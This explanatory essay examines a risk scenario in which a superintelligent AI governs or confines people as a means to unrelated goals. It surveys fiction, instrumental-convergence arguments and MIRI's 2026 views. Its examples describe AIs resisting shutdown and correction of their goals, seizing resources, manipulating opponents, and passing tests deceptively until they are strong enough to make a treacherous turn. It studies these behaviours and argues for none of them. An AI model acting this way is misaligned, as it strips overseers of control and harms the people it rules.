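# AI control over people as a means to other goals: a long-run risk scenario

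## What it means for an AI to control people as a means

AI control over people as a means to other goals is a long-run AI risk scenario in which a very capable AI governs, confines, employs or studies people because this helps it achieve something else. The AI neither hates people nor enjoys ruling them. The scenario lies between a future in which people stay in charge of AI and one in which AI wipes them out.

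In a hypothetical case, an AI runs a vast research programme to work out the properties of every possible chemical compound, a goal that has nothing to do with people. The AI is more powerful than any government, but its robots cannot yet do all the repair work in its mines, power stations and laboratories, and human bodies are its best source of data on how some compounds behave in living tissue. It therefore keeps several million people in towns it manages. It assigns their work, decides where they may travel, records their health and stops them from building their own computers, and they cannot vote it out or switch it off. It also feeds them well and treats their illnesses, because sick people work badly and give poor data.

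*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) points out that an instruction to cure cancer does not by itself rule out kidnapping human test subjects. In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that gives everyone tumours because drug trials on the whole population are the fastest way to find a cure. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes Russell's passage to question whether anyone would ever build such a system.

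### Goals, misalignment and takeover

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. In the invented case, the chemistry is the final goal and running the towns is instrumental. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns against picturing an instrumental goal as an urge, and uses the tax return as an example. Many people file one every year without having a drive to do it, because they want to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. An AI could manage a population for the same kind of reason.

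Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates "power-to", the capacity to get things done, from "power-over", the ability to make others do what they would not otherwise do. The thesis concerns power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients gain too. The thesis alone therefore does not show that an AI would seek power over people, but Bales offers two further reasons it might. People's labour could serve the AI's goals, and people who remain free might shut the AI down or build a competitor. Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, describes people as "uncertain variables" in the plans of an advanced AI, which would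 seek control over them for that reason and so end up governing them.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers or users intended. Some of the definitions Thorstad compares concern an AI's goals and others its behaviour, but under all of them misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad's trivial example is an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which would not take away anyone's freedom. The AI that runs the towns is much more misaligned, because it gives people's loss of power far too little weight or values its research so highly that the loss hardly counts. Thorstad doubts that misalignment will become this severe, and that doubt applies to the managed towns as much as to extinction.

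Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Takeover means that AI systems gain effectively all power over the world's affairs without people's real consent. Disempowerment is people's loss of the ability to shape their collective future, whether or not they survive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues in six premises that strong incentives to build powerful AI agents could lead to misaligned systems that seek power, and then to the full disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith's rough estimate at the time was a 5 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. None of the premises covers what the AI would then do with people. One possibility is instrumental control, in which an AI holds lasting power over what people do or what happens to them because that power serves another goal.

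People in that position could still live in some comfort. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment as a different endpoint from extinction and from the collapse of civilization, and note that it is compatible with survival and material prosperity. Bales divides disempowerment more finely:

- Domination is illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing everyday life.
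- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilization.

The people in the managed towns have food, homes and friends, so they are only partly incapacitated, but they are as disenfranchised as they would be in prison.

### Malice, concern and usefulness

Indifference is enough to give an AI an incentive to control people. According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of a formal model, a system that merely does not care about its operators' goals can have reasons to manipulate or exploit them. An AI might also control people out of malice, as popular accounts of dangerous machines often assume. But Sienicki and Sienicki argue that asking whether AI will hate humanity gives little guidance, since a badly specified objective or a reckless deployment can do the same damage without ill will.

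Love of power resembles malice in that control is part of the AI's final goal. *Godseed* (2014) describes a "control freak" AI that builds sensors and back doors into every gadget and every living species, and has no purpose beyond control. Unlike the AI in the chemistry case, such an AI would go on controlling people who were of no use to it.

Concern for people's good is a very different motive, but it can also lead to control. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that computers might keep people as pets if people were lucky. Sparrow (2023) replies in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would be unfree even if they were treated kindly. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one party dominates another if it can arbitrarily interfere in choices that the other is in a position to make. By this definition, an AI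 that could overrule people whenever it liked would dominate them even if it never did so.

In the managed towns, AI treats people well because they are useful. This could be hard to distinguish from concern, since either motive would provide clinics and full shops. The difference appears when someone stops being useful. Suppose a woman in one of the towns grows too old to work, and the AI can get no more data from her body. An AI that cares about her would keep treating her, while one that only uses people would need some further reason, such as keeping her relatives calm and at work. An AI might also care about people a little while using them a great deal.

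### When control would pay

An AI with power over people and no final goal that concerns them would have alternatives to managing them. It could leave them alone and work around them, or trade with them. It could also kill them or drive them off, and put their land and materials to other uses.

Trade differs from control because people can refuse an offer and keep what they have, but the distinction is not always sharp. Bales notes that a rich AI could direct human labour by hiring people, which need not damage their daily lives and might improve them. He adds that critics have long accused human trade institutions of wielding power over poorer parties. If one AI owned all the farmland, few people could refuse its offer of work, and trade would effectively have become control.

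Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) argue in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, the paper behind MIRI's summary, that an AI indifferent to people would not by default leave them alone. In their model, an agent with no preferences about a region strips it of resources whenever doing so yields more resources than it uses. They note that a square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds about a hundred million more in living matter. Richer sources of energy elsewhere in space would not change the result, because the agent could take those as well. It would leave people alone only if clearing the Earth used more resources than it gained. The agent could also trade with people, but would do so only while trade yielded more than force.

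These options can be set side by side in a simple comparison. Let *Y* be what managed people yield to the AI's final goal, counting their labour, their data and the safety that comes from keeping them away from its machines. Let *C* be the cost of keeping and guarding them. Let *N*, *T* and *R* be the net values of neglect, trade and removal. The AI chooses control only if

*Y* − *C* > *N*, *Y* − *C* > *T* and *Y* − *C* > *R*.

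The comparison is an illustration. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and a real system might not weigh its options so neatly.

Suppose that an AI that controls people gets 12 units of value from them and uses 5 to manage them, for a net value of 7. Trade is worth 6, because the AI has to give something in return for what it gets. Removal is worth 4, because the AI gains the land but loses the workers, and its robots do the workers' jobs poorly. Neglect is worth 2, because people keep most of what the AI could use. The AI therefore chooses control. Some years later, it has better machines that can do the repair work and make fuller use of the land. The value of removal rises to 9, so the AI removes the people.

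| Policy | Value with early machines | Value with better machines |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 12 − 5 = 7 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| Trade | 6 | 6 |
| Removal | 4 | 9 |
| Neglect | 2 | 2 |

The AI feeds and houses people while that is the best use of them, and the same calculation later leads it to get rid of them. Its goals stay the same throughout and it never bears anyone ill will, so its lack of malice doesn't determine how it treats people.

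People who can fight back also make control more expensive. If sabotage and escapes raise the cost of guarding from 5 to 7, control is worth only 5, and with the early machines the AI does better by trading. Bales similarly argues that an AI might prefer commerce to force because people would retaliate, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, and the attempt might fail. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), which models an AI that taxes people, also finds that a misaligned AI with a vast advantage in strength would not necessarily cause catastrophe.

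Better machines could also reduce the resources needed to guard people. If guarding takes 2 instead of 5 while people still yield 12, control is worth 10 and removal is worth 9. This combination seems unlikely if the AI keeps people for their labour, because machines that can guard people with so few resources would probably do much of that labour as well. If the yield falls to 8, control is worth 6 and removal is again worth more to the AI. People whom the AI keeps for data might stay valuable for longer.

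The degree of misalignment matters, because an AI that cares a little about people may still choose to control them. With the early machines, an AI that subtracts half a unit for people's loss of freedom still prefers control, worth 6.5, to trade, worth 6. If it subtracts 2 units, control is worth only 5 and the AI trades instead. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a more general result: an agent that cares somewhat about a region will still interfere there if the resources it gains are worth more to it elsewhere than the most it could lose, by its own preferences, in that region.

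The Live Science article *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, about a book by Gregory Stock, presents the view that a future AI would have no need to get rid of humanity because people are so useful. In the example, this is true as long as the first column of values holds. Bostrom warned against relying on instrumental reasons of this sort to keep an AI safe. An AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people for years, but once it expected to get more digits by destroying people, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn."

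An AI might benefit from controlling people only briefly, or never. Bales argues that control is useful only to an AI strong enough to hold power over people but still weak enough to need their work or fear their interference, a range of ability he calls the Goldilocks zone. If AI improves gradually, some systems should pass through this zone. But any AI able to overpower humanity might already be so capable that it would gain little from human labour and have little reason to fear human anger. An AI that outgrows the zone would not necessarily remove people. Bales suggests that one with narrow goals might control people for a time, then leave them alone once they no longer offered it anything or threatened it.

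## Machine rule as imagined from 1863 to the 1990s

The idea that machines might rule people because people are useful to them is older than the computer. An early version appeared in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, and for more than a century the idea was found mainly in satire and science fiction. Stories are poor evidence of what a real AI would do, since a writer can give a machine any motive the plot needs, but they show which motives people thought of first. Several of those motives also appear in later research.

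### Butler's domesticated people

On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who signed it "Cellarius". Charles Darwin had published his theory of evolution less than four years earlier, and Butler applied it to machinery. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and selected by their usefulness to people, as animals are by natural selection. Butler predicted that people would in time become "the inferior race" because they kept giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves.

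Butler's machines never attack anyone, but each year more people spend their working lives tending them. Butler counts this dependence as the start of servitude. He ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people are already slaves.

In Butler's account, once the machines are supreme, people are to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". The machines treat people kindly because they need people to feed them, repair them, build new ones and turn the dead ones into parts. Butler expects people to be better off tame than they were wild. His machines feel no jealousy, greed or ambition.

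Butler bases his argument that machines would be kind to people on a comparison with livestock. He claims that people treat their animals very well on the whole, and even that meat-eating has added more to animals' happiness than it has taken away. Any doubt about how well livestock are treated is also a reason to doubt that machines would treat people well. Butler expects the kindness to depend on machines needing people in order to reproduce, and he thought machines that could reproduce by themselves were very far off. Such machines would now be called self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Horses lost this kind of protection when engines took over their work, and people then kept far fewer of them.

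The letter grew into Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), and in a preface to the revised edition he recalled that it was the first part of the book he wrote. Three chapters summarise a treatise that once persuaded the people of Erewhon, an imaginary country, to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The treatise repeats the letter's claim that machines would have reason to treat people well, though it expects their rule to be strict. It also argues that nobody resists because machines make people richer and anyone who gave them up would fall behind those who kept them, so people go on improving machines even if they dislike where this leads.

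A second Erewhonian writer disagrees and argues that machines are extra limbs of the human body. Butler had already tried this view in another letter to The Press, in July 1865. If it is right, a better machine makes a person more capable, and there is no separate party to rule over people. Which writer is right depends on whether machines come to act on goals of their own. Steam engines do not, so the second writer had the stronger argument in 1872.

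In a talk from about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, expected thinking machines to overtake people soon after they appeared, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. He did not say why the machines would want control or what they would do with people. In a BBC broadcast in May 1951, he said people might be able to keep machines subservient by turning off the power at the right moments, but thought humanity would still feel humbled. Scholars disagree about how far he was joking.

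### Rule for people's own good

By then two science fiction writers had described machines that take control because their makers told them to look after people. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, which Astounding Science Fiction (1947) published that July, small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town on a distant planet. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They offer every household a free trial, take over the bank and the police, and ask people to sign over their property in return for complete service. One tells Underhill, a salesman whose business they are ruining, that police will be unnecessary once every human being is "completely supervised".

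The humanoids take the directive literally. They remove door knobs, kitchen knives, sewing needles, footballs and a boy's pocketknife. They ban driving and most active sports. They take away the novels Underhill's wife reads, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations, and then her sweets, because being even slightly overweight shortens life. His daughter gives up the violin because she can never play as well as her new teachers.

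The humanoids' inventor, an old man named Sledge, explains their origin in the part of the story reprinted in *Doorway Into Time*, an anthology edited by Sam Moskowitz. A weapon based on his research had devastated his home planet, and he wanted machines that no politician or general could use for war. He therefore built their central brain so that nobody could change its directive. Years later a man came to kill him, and Sledge learned that the humanoids had used surgery, drugs and hypnosis on many people who were unhappy under their care. They operated on the attacker too, and he woke up smiling, having forgotten why he came. Sledge then tried to rewrite the directive, and the humanoids removed him from the planet. They also decided to move the planet's whole population elsewhere, because the attack had shown that the brain's defences were too weak.

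These actions have different motives. The humanoids confiscate a pocketknife to keep the boy safe, which is their final goal. When they empty a planet to protect the brain, they are controlling people as a means, because a damaged or altered brain could no longer keep anyone safe. The humanoids take over people's property to extend their service, but they have no use for people's labour, and according to Sledge they have no emotions. They would go on looking after a person too old to work, unlike the AI in the managed towns of the previous section. At the end of the story, Sledge has had the operation himself and is content, and Underhill pretends to be happy to avoid it.

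Asimov (1950) describes a much gentler rule in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. Computers called the Machines plan the economy of a world with 3.3 billion people, but small things have begun to go wrong. A canal in Mexico is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine is producing too little, and a steel company is producing too much. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who dislike taking orders from the Machines. He plans to outlaw the group.

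The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines are causing the trouble themselves. Asimov's robots must obey a First Law that forbids them to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Machines work for everyone at once, so they apply the law to humanity as a whole. Calvin's reasoning then runs as follows:

1. Economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else.
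2. The destruction of the Machines would be the most likely cause of such disruption.
3. The Machines must therefore preserve themselves, for humanity's sake.
4. Members of the Society threaten them, so the Machines arrange for these men to lose their influence.

The Machines do as little damage as they can. A factory owner loses his plant and gets a lesser job, and an engineer loses charge of the canal. People who ignore the Machines' advice do not escape their control, because the Machines learn from each act of disobedience how far a given manager tends to stray. They then bias their next answer so that he ends up doing what they wanted anyway. They also refuse to explain any of this, since the truth would hurt people's pride.

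Calvin admits that she is guessing, but her argument is an early example of self-preservation as an instrumental goal. She says the Machines protect themselves because they cannot look after humanity if someone switches them off, and they control their opponents to prevent this. She does not appeal to the Third Law, which requires Asimov's robots to protect their own existence. Asimov also raises a difficulty with letting a machine decide what is good for people. Calvin says that humanity might be happiest in a farming society, a caste system or anarchy, and that the Machines would steer people towards whichever it was without asking them. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful because there will be no more wars. She also doubts that people ever had much say in their future.

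### A dictator that experiments on people

*The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) summarises the British novelist's three books, published in 1966, 1974 and 1977. An American president hands the country's nuclear defence to Colossus, a computer designed by the scientist Charles Forbin. Colossus links itself to its Soviet counterpart, and together they control the world's nuclear arsenal and can dictate policy to every government. Colossus rules by fear, much as a human dictator might, executing people who try to sabotage it and destroying Los Angeles. It keeps Forbin under a kind of house arrest and uses him as its spokesman.

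In the second novel, *The Fall of Colossus*, the computer experiments on people to understand emotion. Dellinger describes one test of whether an artist will give up his life to try to save the Mona Lisa, which he does. The description from the publisher, Hachette, refers to "emotion research centres" where Colossus authorises savage acts to measure people's resistance and feelings. This is an early case of an AI that controls people partly to study them, because Colossus has no emotions of its own to examine.

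According to Hachette, the research centres are also part of Colossus's brief to improve the human race. In the third novel, Martians demand half the Earth's oxygen, which would kill a quarter of the population. Colossus is willing to let them take it because it expects the Sun to swallow the Earth one day and wants people to have a refuge on Mars. A gentler bargain eventually makes losing that much oxygen unnecessary, and Colossus stays on as humanity's guardian until people know enough to protect themselves. Like Asimov's Machines, it works for humanity as a whole, but it accepts far greater harm to individuals.

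Colossus also resembles a human ruler more than the earlier machines do. It predicts that Forbin will come "to respect and love me", and by the second novel a sect worships it as a god. Colossus may be vain, though it could predict love without wanting it, and it might welcome worship simply because worshippers obey.

### Pets, components and livestock

Marvin Minsky's remark about pets comes from a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine. The article quotes him as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only at the computers' sufferance. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him on another point, a forecast of human-level machines within three to eight years. The remark doesn't explain why a computer would want pets. People keep dogs for company or out of affection, and a machine that needed neither would have no obvious use for a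 human pet. People's safety would then depend on an unexplained fondness, and Sparrow objects that even a fond owner is still a master.

"The Coming Technological Singularity", an essay that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, predicts that people will create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Human extinction is one possible result, but Vinge suggests that it may not be the most frightening one, and asks readers to think of how people treat animals. A superhuman mind would still have many jobs for minds of roughly human ability, such as running individual devices or handling its own lower functions. Some of these minds might only process signals. Others might seem very human, but with a devotion to one task that would now put a person in a mental hospital.

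Few of these workers would be people in the ordinary sense, and Vinge says that there might be no flesh-and-blood humans among them. An AI could therefore need a great deal of human-level intelligence and still have no reason to keep people, if it could make or copy suitable minds more easily. That weakens the protection Butler's people had, because their masters needed living humans to do the work. The workers who need protection might also be artificial.

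Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, presented machine rule as a forecast in *March of the Machines* (1997). He described a 2050 in which machines run the Earth and people survive largely as labour, living under machines much as farm and working animals now live under people. Butler had made the same comparison, but he promised that people would be comfortable.

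In Warwick's account, ordinary incentives start the move towards this future. Companies automate to save money, and armies give their weapons more independence because rival armies do the same. Some machines will be able to modify themselves, and those that drift towards a "will to survive" will be harder to switch off. Machines can also expand their minds almost without limit and travel to parts of space where people cannot live. Near the end of the book, Warwick expects humanity to become "merely an insignificant historical dot". This fits badly with the labourers of 2050, unless they are useful only for a time, because machines with all these advantages would soon have better workers than people.

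In the *New Statesman*, John Durant objected to a passage in Warwick's book in which the chess computer Deep Blue deliberately lets Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing him who is the better player. Deep Blue searched for strong moves and had no pride. Two reviewers in *Human Physiology*, Medvedev and Aldasheva, repeated the argument of Butler's second Erewhonian that machines are man-made human organs. They added that people could use other machines to put down a rebellion. Durant's objection doesn't undermine Warwick's argument from competition, since a company can automate and an army can build autonomous weapons even if the machines have no pride. The point about putting down a rebellion is a stronger objection, but it assumes that people would still control enough machines to do it.

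### The works sorted by motive

| Why the machines control people | Works | What the machines want from people |
|---|---|---|
| People's services are useful | Butler (1863 and 1872) | Feeding, repair and construction |
| | Vinge (1993) | Work by minds of human ability |
| | Warwick (1997) | Labour |
| Their instructions concern people's good | Williamson (1947) | Safety and obedience to the rules |
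| | Asimov (1950) | No interference with the Machines |
| | Jones (1966 to 1977) | Obedience and data on emotion |
| No clear reason given | Turing (1951) | Not stated |
| | Minsky (1970) | Perhaps company |

Machines that control people without malice therefore appear from the start of this literature. Butler's machines are calm and free of ambition, and Williamson's feel nothing at all. Asimov's Machines avoid even small harms where they can. Vinge's scenario requires no ill will either, only a superhuman mind with work to assign. Human-like pride is clearest in Warwick's account of Deep Blue, and Colossus may have it too. Colossus acts most cruelly of these rulers, but its experiments and executions serve its assigned task and do not require it to enjoy suffering.

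The machines that rule for people's good have a final goal that concerns people, so they cannot simply dispose of humanity when it stops being useful. Butler's and Warwick's machines could, but neither writer gives them a definite goal that human labour serves, beyond the machines' own upkeep, survival and growth. None of these works describes an AI like the one in the managed towns, which has a precise goal unrelated to people and uses them to pursue it.

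## The turn from hostile machines to indifferent ones, 2000 to 2014

In the early 2000s a small group of researchers and philosophers began to ask what a superintelligence would do if it cared about something unrelated to people. By 2014 they had developed an argument that such an AI would have reasons to gain power over people. Most expected it to use that power to get rid of people, and few considered that it might keep and manage them.

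### Proofs, paperclips and cheesecakes

One early example came from Marvin Minsky, who had also made the remark about pets. The 2003 edition of a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credits him with the suggestion that an AI built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the task. (AI did help to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, on computers that people had given it.)

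Also in 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute now called MIRI, had written about a paperclip-making AI on a mailing list that March. The mathematical AI and the paperclip AI have very different goals, but people lose the planet in both scenarios.

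Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" explains why people so often expect machines to be hostile rather than indifferent. People predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position, which works because human brains are much alike. Yudkowsky recalls old science fiction magazine covers on which an alien monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and gave the monster the same taste, although a creature that evolved on another planet would have no reason to share it. People who expect a machine to crave revenge or obedience may be making the same mistake.

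Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that an AI would do something just because it could. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but nobody should expect it to unless it has some reason. Similarly, an AI that could run every town on Earth might never do so.

The chapter contains the best-known statement of the new view. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out ...". This sentence often introduces readers to the idea that an AI might use people without malice, but it describes removing people, because an AI that takes them apart for their atoms cannot also put them to work.

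### Intelligence and final goals

In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end, which an agent can use whatever its goal is. If the thesis is right, an AI could be intelligent enough to overpower people without having values that would stop it from harming them.

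In *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these arguments to a wide audience, Bostrom sees nothing paradoxical about an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He thinks a simple goal like this would be easier to build into a machine than human values, because a grain of sand is much easier to define than a good life.

Mark Waser had taken the opposite view in 2008, arguing that ethics is "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", so highly capable machines would tend to become ethical. His argument is plausible for agents of similar strength, which do better when they can trust each other, but less convincing for an AI that could take what it wanted from people without their trust.

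Some philosophers would say that a truly intelligent being must see what is right and act on it. Bostrom defines intelligence more narrowly, and an AI that was not intelligent in their sense could still be superb at planning. But the thesis only concerns what is possible, so it does not show that the AI systems companies build will have goals that are bad for people.

### What almost any goal requires

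Orthogonality alone makes an advanced AI seem unpredictable, since it could have any goal. But the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless someone explicitly counteracted them. He presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a presentation transcript, describes a robot whose only goal is to play and win chess games. It can't play if it is switched off, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. It will also break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. Omohundro compares it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", though the robot needs no human personality to behave this way.

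The robot also has a strong reason to improve itself, because better software would help it in every later game. But a change could accidentally alter its goals and ruin those games, so it will study itself closely before changing anything. If its makers deny it access to its own code, Omohundro expects it to treat the barrier as a problem to solve, for example by building another system to run the improved program.

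He argues that self-improvement pushes an AI towards the economists' ideal of a rational agent. Suppose someone would rather be in Memphis than New York, New York than Chicago, and Chicago than Memphis. That person could drive in circles for ever, wasting time and fuel. Competitors in markets and in evolution exploit such weaknesses once they find them. An AI that can inspect its own design could remove its weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

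The result would be an agent with a utility function, *U*, which gives each possible outcome *o* a number for how desirable it is. The agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility, the sum over all outcomes of

*P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*),

where *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes that action.

The formula shows why resources are useful for so many goals. Extra money, energy or computing power makes more actions possible and need not rule out any that were possible before. The best action on the longer list is therefore at least as good as the best on the shorter one, whatever *U* is. A switched-off AI has no actions to choose from. However, the extra actions may be no use, and getting resources has drawbacks of its own.

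An agent also has reason to protect its utility function, because it judges any proposed change by its current goals. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would be content with its new goal after the change, but beforehand it has strong reason to stop the arsonist. An AI would have the same reason to resist people who want to correct its goals.

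Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have an odd goal that refers to its own utility function, or might delete parts of a very large utility function to save storage. The third exception, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that an AI in a conflict could give itself a real desire to punish anyone who harms it, even when doing so harms its own interests, and reveal this desire to deter its opponents. Such an AI would start out indifferent and adopt something very like malice because it was useful. People who defied it could then suffer more than its original goal required.

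Another possible failure leads to a much less ambitious machine. If a chess robot's goal is to maximize a count of its wins stored in an internal register, it can raise the count without playing, so it doesn't need human opponents or mechanics. It might still have a reason to stop people from switching it off or resetting the register, but it would have little reason to put them to work.

Bostrom's 2012 paper gave the instrumental convergence thesis its standard form. He listed survival, stable final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources as helpful for achieving a wide range of final goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions two exceptions, an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible and one that aims to be as unintelligent as possible, neither of which would have much reason to conquer anything.

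*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critical blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, interprets Omohundro as claiming that for goal-seeking systems the goal will always justify the means. This would be true of an AI with a single final goal, but an AI that also cared about people would count harm to them as a loss and might leave their computers alone. Omohundro ended his talk by recommending that designers build human values into AI along with intelligence.

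### From power to management

Taken together, these works support an argument in four steps:

1. An AI's intelligence does not fix its final goals, so a very capable AI might not care about people.
2. Most final goals are easier to achieve for an agent that survives, keeps its goals, learns more and gains resources.
3. People hold many of the Earth's resources, and they can switch an AI off, change its goals or build a rival to it.
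4. A very capable AI would therefore have reasons to gain power over people, even if it did not care about them at all.

Other considerations, such as the risk of losing a fight, could outweigh these reasons, and later researchers have disputed how widely the second step holds. Only the third step connects the AI's general need for resources and safety to power over people, since an AI alone on an empty planet would have the same instrumental goals but nobody to rule.

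The argument does not cover what the AI would do with the people in its power. It could remove, ignore or manage them, and the four steps give no reason to expect one of these over the others.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly expected an AI to eliminate people rather than control them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observes that people might be a threat to an AI and would certainly be a convenient supply of atoms. If the AI had no other interest in people, killing them would end the threat and free their atoms for other uses, whereas controlling them would leave the atoms in their bodies and at least some of the threat in place.

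Even a goal that concerns people may not protect them. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested that machines could come to value human happiness by learning to recognise it in people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied in his 2008 chapter that an AI trained on smiling faces might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of them. A tiny picture takes far less matter than a living person, so an AI whose only goal was to produce smiling faces would have no reason to keep people alive.

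An AI will go on managing people only if they give it something it can't get with fewer resources in another way. Suppose people do repair work worth 100 units of resources to an AI. Feeding and guarding them takes 5 units, and the AI gives up another 4 that it could gain by using their land differently, so keeping them takes 9 in total. Robots that could do the same work would take 20, so the AI keeps the people. If the robots come to need only 8, the AI replaces the people and they are no longer safe, even though they do the repairs as well as ever and the work is still worth 100.

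If *k* is the cost of keeping people, *l* the value of the land and materials they take up, and *s* the cost of the cheapest substitute for what they provide, management pays only while

*k* + *l* < *s*.

This leaves out the effort of removing people and any concern the AI might have for them, both of which would favour keeping them. It also assumes that the AI needs what people provide. A superintelligence would presumably be good at inventing substitutes, so *s* would tend to fall for most kinds of work, though perhaps not for data that only living people can give.

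### Cooperation by a weak AI

In "Omohundro's 'Basic AI Drives' and Catastrophic Risks" (2010), a reply to Omohundro's paper, Shulman explained why a misaligned AI might not turn on people as soon as it could form a plan, although the four steps might seem to predict that it would. An AI that is too weak to win a conflict has good reason to cooperate with people, and it may do so until it is strong enough to win.

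Suppose total victory is worth 100 to an AI, defeat 0, and cooperation 10, because people reward useful systems with computing power and access. If the AI must decide now, fighting is better only if its chance of winning is above 10 percent. If it can wait and expects its chances to improve, then even with a 15 percent chance today it might do better to cooperate for now and collect the rewards. An AI whose goals need only modest resources would gain less from total victory, so it would need better odds and might never fight.

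Good behaviour by a weak AI is poor evidence about its goals, since an AI that cares about people and one that is waiting for a better chance would both behave well. Suppose a tester thinks a system is equally likely to be trustworthy or misaligned. A trustworthy system always passes the test, and a misaligned one passes 99 times in 100 because it knows what the tester wants to see. After a pass, the probability of misalignment falls only from 50 percent to about 49.7 percent. Further passes add little evidence if the system passes each time for the same reason.

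Bostrom later named this pattern the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*. He added that a misaligned AI might behave better as it became more intelligent, because it would better understand what people wanted from it. Developers who saw this improvement could grow more confident as the danger increased.

The problem is less severe for some systems, because an AI can deliberately deceive a tester only if it can form long-term plans, understand its situation and hide its intentions. Many systems will fail at one of these, and an AI that makes a clumsy attempt to escape reveals a good deal about itself. Researchers may also find things in an AI's internal workings that its behaviour does not show.

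An AI could also use people as a means during the cooperative period. It might pay them, give them good advice and keep their power stations running because it still depended on them. This would not yet be instrumental control, because people could still vote and even switch the AI off. But they could not infer from this good treatment what the AI would do after it had won.

### The argument in 2026

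MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, updated December 2025) argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and that these will very likely be the wrong ones. MIRI still believes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

MIRI expects AI to progress rapidly and cites the game of Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. MIRI adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. If AI overtook people at every kind of work as quickly as it did at Go, it might spend very little time in Bales's Goldilocks zone, where it could rule people but still needed them.

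Physical work could take longer to automate, because a robot workforce needs mines and factories as well as good software. MIRI expects weaker AI systems to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. Such an AI might excel at strategy but still need people to repair its machines, as in the managed towns of the first section. However, MIRI expects stronger systems to fall well outside the human range, which would probably end this reliance on human workers.

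In September 2026, Nate Soares, MIRI's president and Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made the case to a much larger audience. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) wrote that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will most likely die. In October, IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026) reported that he thought this could happen within a decade, which would leave little time for a long period of human servitude.

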